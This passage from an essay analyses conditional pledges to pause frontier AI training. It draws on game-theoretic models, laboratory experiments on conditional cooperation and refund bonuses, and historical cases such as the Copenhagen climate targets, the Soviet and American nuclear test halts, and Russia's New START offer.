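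A written condition can in principle do better than the self-enforcing four. If the pledge requires ten signatures and the states would stick to that condition, all ten gain by signing. But they may not stick to it. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the pledge binds no one and everybody gets 0. If the nine dropped the condition and paused anyway, they would get 27 − 10 = 17 each. If the tenth state expects them to do this, it will refuse to sign and get 27 instead of 20.

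The nine then face the same temptation. If each state expects the rest to go ahead without it, one more drops out at nine, another at eight, and so on until four are left, when another departure would end the pause. A state that thinks its own refusal will set off more refusals has a stronger reason to stay. But a condition above four holds only if the willing states would rather let a worthwhile pause fail than proceed without a holdout. Schmidtz's critics made the same objection, pointing out that his contract works only if the organiser asks once. In the example, asking once would mean that the willing states each give up 17 to keep a promise not to ask again.

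Most treaties on shared environmental problems set a minimum number of members. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, find it puzzling that countries which know they will be tempted to free-ride agree to "tie their hands" in this way. In their model, states play a three-stage game that determines both the minimum and the number of members. The resulting treaty has some members and some outsiders, and the minimum keeps the members in because all of them are needed to reach it. States cannot change the minimum once they have chosen it, so the model leaves out the temptation to go ahead with fewer members.

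The ten-state example shows why states could disagree about the minimum. With a threshold of m, between four and ten, the ten states get an average of 2m each. A state that did not know whether it would be a member or an outsider would therefore vote for ten. A state confident of staying outside would vote for nine, because it would then get 27 while the nine members got 17 each. States would probably guess their own roles quite well, since everyone knows which countries are essential to a pause.

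### "I will if you will"

The pledges discussed so far depend on signatures, which anyone can count. The companies' statements depend on conduct instead, which creates a logical problem even if everyone is honest. Suppose two states each declare "I will pause if you pause", and neither will pause otherwise. Both keep their word if both pause, but they also keep it if both continue training, because then neither condition is met. The declarations therefore give no reason to expect one outcome more than the other. If every leading AI developer had published Anthropic's sentence of June 2026, they could all have continued training without contradicting it.

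Adding more states doesn't ensure that conditional pledges lead to a single outcome. Ten states that each promise to pause "if the other nine do" can keep their promises by all pausing or by all carrying on. When the conditions differ, there may also be several outcomes in between that keep every pledge. Suppose four states would pause if at least four paused in total, two would pause if at least six did, two would pause if at least nine did, and two refuse on any terms. Every pledge is kept if nobody pauses, if only the first four pause, or if only the first six pause.

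A rule for choosing among the consistent outcomes solves this. In Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, each member of a group names a number, k, and offers to contribute if at least k members contribute. The mechanism then carries out the largest set of contributions consistent with all the offers. The procedure for finding that set starts with everyone who is willing on some terms, removes those whose terms are not met, and repeats the check until there is no one left to remove. In the example, eight states are willing on some terms. The two that asked for nine drop out. The other six asked for four or six, so their conditions hold and they pause.

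A state can also protect itself through its choice of k. In the ten-state example, a state that names four or more can never lose by its message, because it pauses only in a group large enough to leave it better off. Reischmann and Oechssler call such messages unexploitable. They prove that if people send only unexploitable messages and keep adjusting them in their own interest, every outcome that lasts is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

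The ten-state example shows how this could reduce free-riding. Four states have pledged to pause if at least four do, and are pausing, while six outsiders refuse and each get a payoff of 12. An outsider can switch its message to "I will if all ten do" without risk, because that pledge has no effect while any other state refuses. If five outsiders happen to switch, the sixth will send the same message, because all ten conditions would then be met, all ten states would pause, and its payoff would rise from 12 to 20.

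Efficiency does not guarantee that every state pauses, however. If seven of the ten states pause, the other three get 21 each, but would get only 20 each if they joined. In this example, the theorem implies that at least seven states end up pausing, which is still much better than the four that would sustain a pause without conditional pledges.

Other papers extend the idea to pledges that can vary in size. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) lets people make their contributions depend on the total. Reischmann designed the mechanism for groups that adjust over time, whereas earlier designers had concentrated on single-round equilibria. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) lets each member offer a chosen amount on condition that the group's total contributions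 reach a level the member also chooses. States could use that form to pledge a partial slowdown, such as a lower cap on the computing power used in training.

In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Heitzig (2025) has all players simultaneously publish, just once, a schedule of what they will do at every level of contribution by the others. He shows that for a wide class of public goods, the strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of players could gain by changing its schedules together, lead exactly to the core. Bagnoli and Lipman's neighbours also reached the core, but they did it by offering money. Heitzig's players don't pool any money, which puts them closer to the position of states deciding how much to restrain their own companies. Ruling out gains by groups as well as by single players matters because states can usually escape a failure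 only by acting together.

None of this needs a world government, since a treaty secretariat, or anyone with the list of messages, could strike out names and announce the result. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, which he marks as very preliminary, Oechssler (2026) assumes there is no central authority and finds that conditional commitments converge on efficient contributions when the same players meet repeatedly. But each state would have to bind itself unilaterally, and it is not obvious what would hold it to its commitment without a central authority. States would also need time to adjust their messages over repeated rounds, and frontier training might continue in the meantime.

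### A pledge that binds, and a list that everyone can read

All of these results assume that a state whose condition has been met will then pause. If it is free to choose again at that point, it is again tempted to keep training. With ten signatures, a state that secretly keeps training gets 27 while the other nine get 17. If all ten reason this way, nobody pauses and the signatures have changed nothing. Economists have used the idea of a self-enforcing agreement mainly to predict how many states will join a treaty, but a state with good reason to join may still have a reason to cheat once it is in. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) addresses this gap.

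Repeated dealings, as in Barrett's second model, and damage to a state's reputation can supply some of the missing force. Barrett's later article describes another source of pressure, trade sanctions on states that stay out. Under sanctions, a state may prefer to join once enough others have, even though it would still rather not do the work the treaty requires. Sanctions therefore affect the decision to sign more directly than the decision to comply. Tabarrok's contract rules out sanctions, because his organiser can offer people money but cannot penalise those who refuse.

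The models also assume that everyone can see who has joined, which a state needs to know to tell whether its own signature matters. Suppose the pledge requires four signatures and three states have signed, but the other seven wrongly believe that a fourth has signed in secret. Each of the seven stays out, expecting to get 12, and each gets 0. Governments can prevent this mistake by publishing the list of signatories. The list would not expose a signatory that goes on training in secret, though, and the nine that had stopped would not know to start again.

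## Do people cooperate more when pledges are conditional?

It is hard to tell which governments would pause if others did and which would rather free-ride, but economists have sorted many students into similar groups. They have volunteers play small games for real money, and they call a person who gives more when others give more a conditional cooperator.

### How many people match what others give

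*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports the standard test, which put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member, including the contributor. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. But a contributed token returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so a selfish player would give nothing whatever the others did, like a state in the ten-state example.

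Each student chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. Each also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group. The other three gave their single contributions, and the experimenters took the selected member's contribution from that student's table. If the three gave 4, 6 and 8, for example, their average was 6, and a selected student who had written 5 beside that number gave 5. The table was in effect a conditional pledge that the experimenters enforced. Everyone knew they would play only once, so nobody had a reason to build a reputation.

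Half of the students, 22 of the 44, offered more as the others gave more. Only four of those promised to match the others exactly. Most offered somewhat less than the others' average, and only about 12 percent of this group's offers were above it. Another 13 offered nothing, whatever the others gave. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then offered less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these patterns.

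Fischbacher and colleagues use this tendency to give slightly less than others to explain why cooperation usually fades when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose everyone gives 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round. Contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 8, then to 6.4, and to about 3.3 by the sixth round, even though nobody in the group is a free-rider. A slowdown in AI training could fade in the same way if each state showed slightly less restraint than its rivals. A full halt leaves less room for this, because a state either trains more capable models or it doesn't.

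The Zurich sample was small, but later work supports its findings. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and refined the definitions of the types. They found that conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and that free-riding was still frequent. Researchers usually put the share of conditional cooperators in the pooled data at 62 percent.

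That is a majority, but a pause may need every state in a small group to join. If governments were like randomly chosen students, the chance that four of them would all be conditional cooperators would be about 15 percent. A pledge that relies on goodwill alone would therefore often face at least one state that prefers to free-ride.

### Getting the money back

Researchers can test an assurance contract by running the same fundraising game with and without a refund. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reviews the early laboratory comparisons, one of which Schmidtz ran with two economists. All of them found higher contributions with a refund, although in one the difference was not statistically significant. Another found that refunds helped more when the threshold was relatively high. That makes sense, because a high threshold gives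 contributors more reason to fear that the project will fail and their money will be wasted.

*Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods* (Croson and Marks, 1999) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with new ones. It also found that people contributed more when the step return was higher, meaning that a threshold good was worth more relative to what people gave up to get it. In the ten-state example, a pause by all ten is worth 300 in total and the states give up 100 to get it, so the step return is 3. If governments thought the danger half as great, it would be 1.5. All ten would still gain from a joint pause, but on this evidence fewer of them might sign up.

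Refunds have looked less important in recent work. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) studied a game in which every contribution brought some benefit and reaching a threshold brought an extra one. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and contributions were only slightly higher when people automatically got a refund if their group fell short. Refunds did relatively poorly when people chose afterwards whether to take them. A pause may have a similar mix of benefits, since even a partial halt could buy some time. If so, making pledges conditional on enough others joining may increase cooperation less than the simpler theory suggests.

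Outside the laboratory, List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds in 1999 on 3,000 high-income households in central Florida with a record of giving to charity. The University of Central Florida was raising money for computers costing $3,000 each, and the researchers assigned each computer to a group of 500 households. The letters told donors how much of the price the university already had. Half of the letters promised a refund if the group missed its target, and the other half said the university would then spend the money on other costs.

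| Already covered | Still needed | Raised without a refund offer | Raised with a refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The refund offer raised total giving by 21 percent, entirely through larger gifts, since 91 people gave with the offer and 92 without it. With or without a refund, the groups starting at 67 percent of the price passed their target and the others fell far short, so the offer made no difference to which computers the university could buy. Money already in hand had a much stronger effect. Raising it from 10 to 67 percent of the price increased donations from $581 to $3,260.

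A state that has already stopped training is something like the university's starting money. It leaves fewer states to recruit, and it may convince the others that somebody takes the danger seriously. If the comparison holds, one unconditional pause by a major developer could do more to bring others in than carefully worded conditions. But the university had that money before it wrote to anyone, whereas the first state to stop would take the risk that a conditional pledge is supposed to remove.

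*Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods* (2016) reports a later field experiment with an Australian charity. When there was no starting money, offering refunds together with rebates raised both the number of donors and the size of their gifts. Donors to both charities paid in advance, so the only promise left to worry about was the charity's promise to return the money. A treaty secretariat lacks this advantage because a state cannot deposit a year of not training AI with a neutral party.

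### Paying people when the project fails

Tabarrok's bonus, which experimenters call a refund bonus, has done better in laboratory experiments than the plain refund. The first experiment on it, Cason and Zubrickas's *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), found that people responded to bonuses broadly as the theory predicted, with the systematic deviations expected of people who usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Cason and Zubrickas's *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019) found that bonuses also raised success rates substantially when contributors could choose among several projects.

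The most detailed test is *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), an experiment with 280 students, mostly in groups of ten at Purdue University. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars. Each student had a private value for it between 20 and 100, so an average group valued it at about 600. For two minutes, students could pledge as often as they liked while a screen showed everyone's pledges. They could not withdraw a pledge, and the computer collected the money if the total reached 300. Some projects offered no bonus, some offered 20 percent on every pledge if the project failed, and some offered the 20 percent only on pledges made in the first minute.

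| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Every project in the experiment would have made its group better off, but without a bonus more than half of the groups did not fund theirs. These projects tended to fail early. When pledges started slowly, people took it as a sign that others would not pay and held back too, as one would expect of conditional cooperators. Groups with a bonus were much better at making up for a slow start.

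When all pledges earned the bonus, students tended to wait. Pledges then arrived in a rush in the last few seconds, and some groups narrowly missed the target. In 206 of those 220 campaigns, one person could at some point have completed the funding, yet at least 73 of the 206 failed. Restricting the bonus to the first minute brought pledges forward and reduced the amount paid in bonuses. The success rate was also higher than with the bonus on all pledges, but not significantly. For a treaty, this suggests rewarding early signatures. Governments have months rather than seconds to act, but they too sometimes wait until just before a deadline.

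A newer experiment by the same three economists more closely resembles a pause that needs only some states to join. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), each participant owns an asset, and a buyer's offer goes through only if enough owners agree to sell. Owners who hold out can earn more than those who sell, much as outsiders do better than signers when only four of the ten states pause. In the second half of the sessions, groups offered a bonus reached the required number of sales nearly twice as often as groups without one, and total sales were 35 percent higher.

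These results are encouraging, but Tabarrok and Zubrickas both helped devise the mechanism they were testing, so independent replications would be useful. In each case, the experimenters were also there to pay the bonus and carry out the deal.

Groups can also do well without a bonus if they can keep adjusting their conditions. The 2022 paper by Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos also reports a laboratory test of its mechanism, in which each offer depends on the group's total. Over time, almost all the stable outcomes were efficient, and players contributed significantly more than in an ordinary voluntary game. The computer worked out which conditions were met and took the contributions, so players could not back out of their offers.

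### Games that resemble treaties

Crowdfunding backers mostly care whether the project succeeds, but people in a treaty also notice who has stayed out. In a game that Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied in a 2009 paper, players could set up an institution that punished members who failed to contribute, then decide whether to bring it into force once they knew who had joined. The punishments were automatic. Players often formed institutions, and contributions rose when they did. But they were unwilling to go ahead with an institution that let some players benefit without contributing, even where theory allowed for one.

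David McEvoy, Todd Cherry and John Stranlund found something similar in a 2015 paper on environmental agreements. Their players voted on a minimum number of members before deciding whether to join. Purely self-interested players should choose the most efficient minimum and then reach it. Some instead favoured a larger group than was efficient, which left fewer people outside, and some blocked an efficient group by refusing to join. The experimenters think these players disliked unequal outcomes. Players could not cheat, because anyone who joined a group that reached its minimum had to contribute.

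Both experiments cast doubt on the four-state pause in the ten-state example, because many people would apparently rather everyone got 0 than get 2 themselves while each outsider gets 12. Governments may focus more on payoffs than students do, but they also answer to voters, and an opposition party could easily attack a government for stopping when others didn't. The same dislike of free-riders might help a treaty that requires every state to join, since it makes the threat to let the pause fail more believable.

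Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much restraint is enough. In a 2012 paper on climate negotiations, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation, using groups of ten who would all lose money if their total contributions fell below a threshold. Players could announce in advance what they meant to give, but the announcements weren't binding. When players knew the threshold, most groups cooperated enough to avoid the loss, even when they were unsure how large it would be. When they knew only the range in which the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. Each player could then hope that a slightly smaller contribution would still be enough.

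This experiment did not enforce promises, so its first result is good news for states. A clear threshold can keep a group cooperating because everyone can see that contributing less will bring disaster. But AI has no clear threshold. Experts disagree about how capable a model must be before it is catastrophically dangerous, and about how much a few months' delay would help. Setting a precise number of signatures in a treaty would not resolve this uncertainty.

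In a 2021 paper, Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels compared ways of negotiating commitments among players who differed in what they gained from cooperation and what it cost them. Some groups negotiated a uniform commitment for everyone, while others negotiated a separate commitment for each player or a common formula adjusted to each player's circumstances. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not the experimenters enforced agreements, and enforcement increased cooperation most under that commitment. A pause under which every state halts the same kind of training run is close to a uniform commitment. A treaty with a different computing limit for each country would be less simple.

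### From students to governments

Most of these experiments show whether people will sign a pledge but not whether they would keep it, because the computer usually carried out the pledges. The Zurich tables are a partial exception. Students filling them in chose what to do after the others had contributed, when giving nothing would have paid more, and half still chose to give. This suggests that some people would keep an "I will if you will" promise without being forced, at least when it costs them a few dollars.

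A government would have far more at stake than the participants, who earned about $21 on average in Zurich and about $26 at Purdue. It is easy to be fair with such sums, and a minister deciding about a technology with military uses is also deciding for millions of people who may not share the minister's scruples. But governments also have some advantages. They are few, they have analysts to work out what a pledge implies, and they can talk for months before signing.

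The Purdue students also all placed a positive value on the project and disagreed only over who should pay. Some governments may think that a pause would do more harm than good, as Amodei does, and neither a refund nor a modest bonus would persuade them. Experiments on threshold goods are evidence about how to organise governments that already want roughly the same thing.

The largest difference between these games and an AI pause is security rivalry. In the games, a free-rider ends up with more money but can't use it against the people who contributed. A state that kept training while its rivals stopped might gain military or economic power over them. This makes an activation condition more valuable than it is in the games, but it also makes a secret breach far more harmful to the states that stopped. A government could therefore support the condition and still refuse to sign without a reliable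 way to check on the others.

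## What have conditional pledges between governments achieved?

Governments have made conditional pledges on climate and arms control, but few changed what anyone else did. After a climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, several governments promised deeper cuts in greenhouse gases if other countries made an effort too. The Soviet Union offered in 1985 to prolong a halt in nuclear tests if the United States joined it, and in 2025 Russia made a similar offer about the limits in an expiring arms treaty. The best candidate for one that did influence others is the halt in nuclear testing of the early 1990s, but there one side stopped before asking for anything in return.

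### Climate offers that waited for each other

The Copenhagen climate summit produced no binding treaty. Countries instead submitted their own targets for 2020, which the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) published in *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*. Several governments included a higher target that would apply only if others acted. The Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advises the Australian government, listed the targets again in its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014). The cuts below are from 1990 levels, except Australia's, which are from 2000 levels.

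| | Without conditions | If others acted | By early 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 30% | No change |
| Norway | 30% | 40% | No change |
| Australia | 5% | Up to 15%, or 25% | No change |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% | Added an unconditional 5% |
| Japan | None | 25% | Now 3.8% below 2005 levels |

None of the five had moved up to its higher target. Japan had abandoned its 25 percent target after the 2011 nuclear disaster, which raised its emissions by shutting down reactors.

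Some of the conditions also depended on one another. According to a UN paper summarised by IISD, a Canadian institute that follows UN negotiations, the developed countries' lower targets added up to a cut of 12 or 13 percent from 1990 levels, and their higher targets to 18 percent. One of Australia's conditions for its 15 percent target was that the advanced economies would together cut 15 to 25 percent. That condition would be met if everyone moved to their higher targets, but if everyone stayed at their lower ones, Australia had a reason to stay low too. Ten states that each promise to pause "if the other nine do" would face the same problem. Nobody at the UN was responsible for working out the largest set of cuts that would satisfy every condition. Even the higher targets fell short of the joint cut of at least 25 percent that Australia required for its 25 percent target.

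Canada tied its target of a 17 percent emissions cut to whatever target the United States finally enacted. The American target, also about 17 percent, rested on a climate bill that the Senate dropped in 2010, so Congress enacted no target for Canada to match.

### What counts as a comparable effort?

The EU offered to raise its emissions cut from 20 to 30 percent "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed "adequately". Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland used much the same wording. None of them said how to judge whether countries' cuts were comparable.

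Whether the condition had been met could depend on the base year. The United States offered to cut emissions to about 17 percent below their 2005 level, which was only about 4 percent below 1990, far less than the EU's 20 percent. But the EU's target was equivalent to a cut of about 14 percent from 2005, so measured from that year the United States was offering more. A European could therefore argue from accurate figures that the condition had not been met, and an American that it had.

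The EU had also not said who would judge whether its condition was met, or by when, so its own governments had to decide, and they argued mostly about cost. In May 2010 the European Commission estimated that a 30 percent cut would cost €81 billion in 2020. Because of the recession, that was only slightly more than the €70 billion it had estimated for the 20 percent cut two years earlier. The environmental group Bellona (2010) reported that the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, still did not recommend moving to 30 percent immediately, because Germany, Poland, Italy and others were opposed.

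EU leaders put off the decision that June, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 postpone until October 2010 decision* (2010). A year later, an attempt to raise the target failed in the European Parliament, as Resources' *EU rejects 30% emissions cut* reported. Poland also refused to go even from 20 to 25 percent and blocked a joint statement by environment ministers that had seemed nearly settled, according to Agence Europe's *Poland puts brakes on roadmap 2050* (2011).

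Poland had its own reason to oppose new emissions targets, since it got 88 percent of its electricity from coal. But other countries' inaction gave it a respectable argument. DW quotes Poland's environment minister writing to his counterparts that it was too soon to set targets for the years after 2020 when the United States and China had not agreed to curb their emissions. A condition meant to put pressure on outsiders can also help opponents at home, who only have to point out that it hasn't been met.

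### Australia's precise conditions

Vagueness was less of a problem in Australia. Its government published a list of tests for each target, some with numbers, and in 2014 the Climate Change Authority checked them clause by clause:

- **Beyond 5 percent:** met. The main emitters had announced targets, and countries had agreed rules for reporting and checking emissions.
- **15 percent:** unclear. The advanced economies were heading for a joint cut of 12 to 18 percent, against the 15 to 25 that Australia required. The world also had to be on track to stabilise greenhouse gases at 510 to 540 parts per million, and studies pointed to about 550, with wide uncertainty.
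- **25 percent:** not met.

The Authority thought readers could legitimately disagree about the 15 percent target, even with figures to judge it by. Some business groups disputed the finding in favor of going beyond 5 percent, arguing that the big developing economies had not promised substantial restraint. The Authority replied that only the 15 and 25 percent targets depended on such promises. It also repeatedly met people who wrongly believed that the conditions required a legally binding treaty.

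The Climate Change Authority, after also weighing other considerations, recommended a cut of at least 15 percent. In *Statement*, its chair, Fraser (2014), called this a responsible response to climate change. The government kept its target at 5 percent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. The Authority repeated in a later report that Australia had met its conditions for going further.

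Strictly speaking, the Australian government broke no promise. Its policy was not to go beyond 5 percent until the tests were met, which ruled out moving early but did not require it to move afterwards. A Labor government had also set the conditions, and by the time the Authority gave its verdict, a conservative coalition had won the 2013 election. A state could copy Australia's precise tests and independent assessor in a pledge to pause AI training, which would settle part of the argument about whether others had done enough, but it would still need a rule obliging it to act on the assessor's findings.

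### Why the climate offers persuaded so few

In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) asked whether an offer by one major emitter, such as the EU, could induce others to do more. They estimated that a cut by any major emitter lowers the cost of cutting for all the others, which widens the range of deals that everyone could accept. But the savings seemed too small to change any emitter's policy much. Trading emission permits would reduce the total cost further, though it would also move wealth between countries. Domestic politics made larger cuts even less likely by giving extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose, such as the coal industry in Poland.

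Their first finding might be more favourable for an AI pause than for emissions cuts. Much of what a state loses by pausing is its position relative to its rivals, so it would lose much less if they paused too. A country that cuts its emissions has to replace its power stations whatever its neighbours do.

Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, tested conditional leadership in a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. Conditional promises could raise contributions if they were credible and if carrying them out substantially affected the followers' welfare, but each of these conditions helped only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. The EU's offer had weak credibility because its members publicly disagreed about whether to honour it. An AI pause proposed by the country with the best models might give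 that country a disproportionate share of the gains, because it would preserve its lead.

The public may not respond to conditional offers either. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (2023), Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States, China, India and other large emitters. In one, they described a hypothetical pledge by a foreign country and asked how far the respondent's own country should cut its emissions. Conditional pledges had no detectable effect on the answers. Unconditional pledges led respondents to favor slightly deeper cuts, but only when the pledge went further than they had already wanted to go.

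Another of the experiments asked people which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology. Participants generally preferred a country whose pledge was entirely unconditional to one that added conditional promises to a modest unconditional cut. Aklin and colleagues suggest that a condition can make a country look unserious. Participants did favour some conditions in their own country's pledge, but mostly on the part beyond what they had been told was needed to prevent dangerous warming.

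Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditions do more to win support at home than to secure deals abroad. Surveys about hypothetical pledges are weak evidence of how governments bargain, especially over a military technology, where voters may care much more about what a rival does. Still, more than 120 countries have made part of their pledges under the 2015 Paris climate agreement conditional on money or on action by other countries, so the results are relevant to a common practice.

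### The Soviet halt in nuclear tests

On 29 July 1985, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. This condition was much easier to check than the EU's, because seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion of any size from far away.

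The Reagan administration refused to join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests and could easily pause, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that American weapons still needed testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times anyway, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986, the Soviet government said it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

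With each extension, the United States benefited from Soviet restraint without having to restrain itself, so the condition put little pressure on it. The ten-state example has the same weakness, since the tenth state has no reason to join if the other nine would pause without it.

The halt did affect people outside the White House. In 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site under an agreement between a private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. This weakened the argument that nobody could verify a test ban. That August, the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union did the same. Congress dropped the measure in October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

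### The halt that spread

Gorbachev tried again on 5 October 1991, with a one-year halt that did not depend on anyone else. That month, Mike Kopetski, a congressman from Oregon, introduced a bill to match it. France suspended its own tests in April 1992, and in October President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law with three provisions on testing:

- The United States would not test before July 1993.
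- It could then carry out up to 15 tests, mainly for safety and reliability.
- It could not test after 30 September 1996 unless another state did so after that date.

The last American test had taken place on 23 September 1992. The law also halted British testing, because Britain used the American site in Nevada.

In July 1993, President Bill Clinton decided not to conduct the 15 nuclear tests and extended the halt until at least September 1994, provided that no other nation tested. If one did, he said, he would direct the Department of Energy to prepare for more tests and would ask Congress to approve them. Russia, which had kept up the Soviet halt, continued it on similar terms.

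China tested a nuclear weapon on 5 October 1993. Clinton ordered the test preparations he had threatened, but he held no test, and in March 1994 he extended the US testing halt for another year. The United States and Russia continued to refrain from testing even though China tested six more times before stopping in July 1996 and France held six tests in 1995 and 1996.

Clinton had good reasons to overlook the breach. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 40, so one more Chinese test barely threatened the American lead. Resuming American tests would also have damaged negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the "unless" clause lifted the American legal ban, but the United States chose not to resume testing. In an AI pause, a state might similarly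 tolerate a breach by a country far behind, but probably not one by its closest rival.

That restraint has since come under strain. In October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, citing their testing programmes. Days later, Russian President Vladimir Putin said Russia had kept to the test-ban treaty but would have to respond in kind if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reported both statements in February 2026 and described Trump's order as a possible end to the American pause. Each leader presented his position as a response to the other side, but they disagreed about whether anyone had already started testing.

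### Russia's offer to keep New START's limits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites. Russia closed its sites to inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, according to *End of Russia-US nuclear accords*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits for as long as the treaty lasted.

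In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the New START treaty's limits on nuclear weapons for a year after it expired on 5 February 2026 if the United States did the same. He did not offer to let inspectors back in. Seismographs can detect most nuclear tests, but without inspections it is hard to know how many warheads sit on each missile. The condition was precise, but neither side could fully check whether the other was meeting it.

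Trump told reporters in October that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but he did not take it up. Accounts of the official answer differ. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026) says Washington did not respond, while a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) says Trump declined. Both accounts are consistent with a long silence that ended as the treaty expired, when Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a better one.

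Russia's foreign ministry then declared that the country was no longer bound by the treaty's terms. A week later, on 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov reversed this position, telling parliament that Russia would keep its moratorium "but only as long as the United States doesn't exceed the said limits". Washington had turned down Russia's offer, so Russia was now limiting itself unilaterally while threatening to stop if the United States went over the limits.

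Nothing has replaced New START. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed this on an American wish to keep what *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls a "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently the ability to load stored warheads onto missiles quickly. Six months after the treaty ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In November, the CSTO, a Russian-led military alliance, formally regretted that nobody had taken up Russia's proposal to keep the treaty's status quo, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

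On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms since the treaty expired. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that officials had low hopes of a major deal. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that the leaders agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete limits.

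Each government is waiting for a different one to move. Trump wants China in any new agreement. China, with a little over 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first, since each has more than 5,000. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too. Putin's offer asked only for American restraint, so it did not address China, the country Washington was most worried about. A pledge between two governments to pause AI could fail in the same way if one of them feared a third.

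### How far the pledges were the cause

The two Soviet halts are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Gorbachev stopped testing in 1985 and again in 1991, and the United States followed only the second time. The later halt was unconditional, but the circumstances had also changed. By 1991 the Cold War was ending, the American government had much less need for new warheads, and scientists had spent years showing how to monitor a ban. Bush also disliked the testing limits and signed them partly because the same law funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas, a month before an election. The 1991 halt gave Kopetski something to match, so it probably affected the timing. It is impossible to say whether Congress would have stopped the tests within a few years anyway.

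Behaviour that fits a pledge is also weak evidence that the pledge worked. The EU's emissions in 2020 were roughly 30 percent below 1990 levels, although it had never adopted the higher target. The pandemic caused part of that fall, and years of climate policy and a shift away from coal caused much of the rest. Russia may be respecting New START's limits because it cannot easily afford to exceed them. Analysts cited in the Reuters report say Moscow wants to avoid an arms race while the war in Ukraine strains its budget.

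The failures are easier to interpret. When a government leaves its policy unchanged after a public offer, as the United States did in 1985, the offer was not enough. But the public record probably makes conditional offers look less effective than they are. A government that expects its offer to be accepted can settle the terms in private and announce an agreement, so the offers that stay on record as pledges are disproportionately those that nobody accepted.

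## Is a conditional pledge more than cheap talk?

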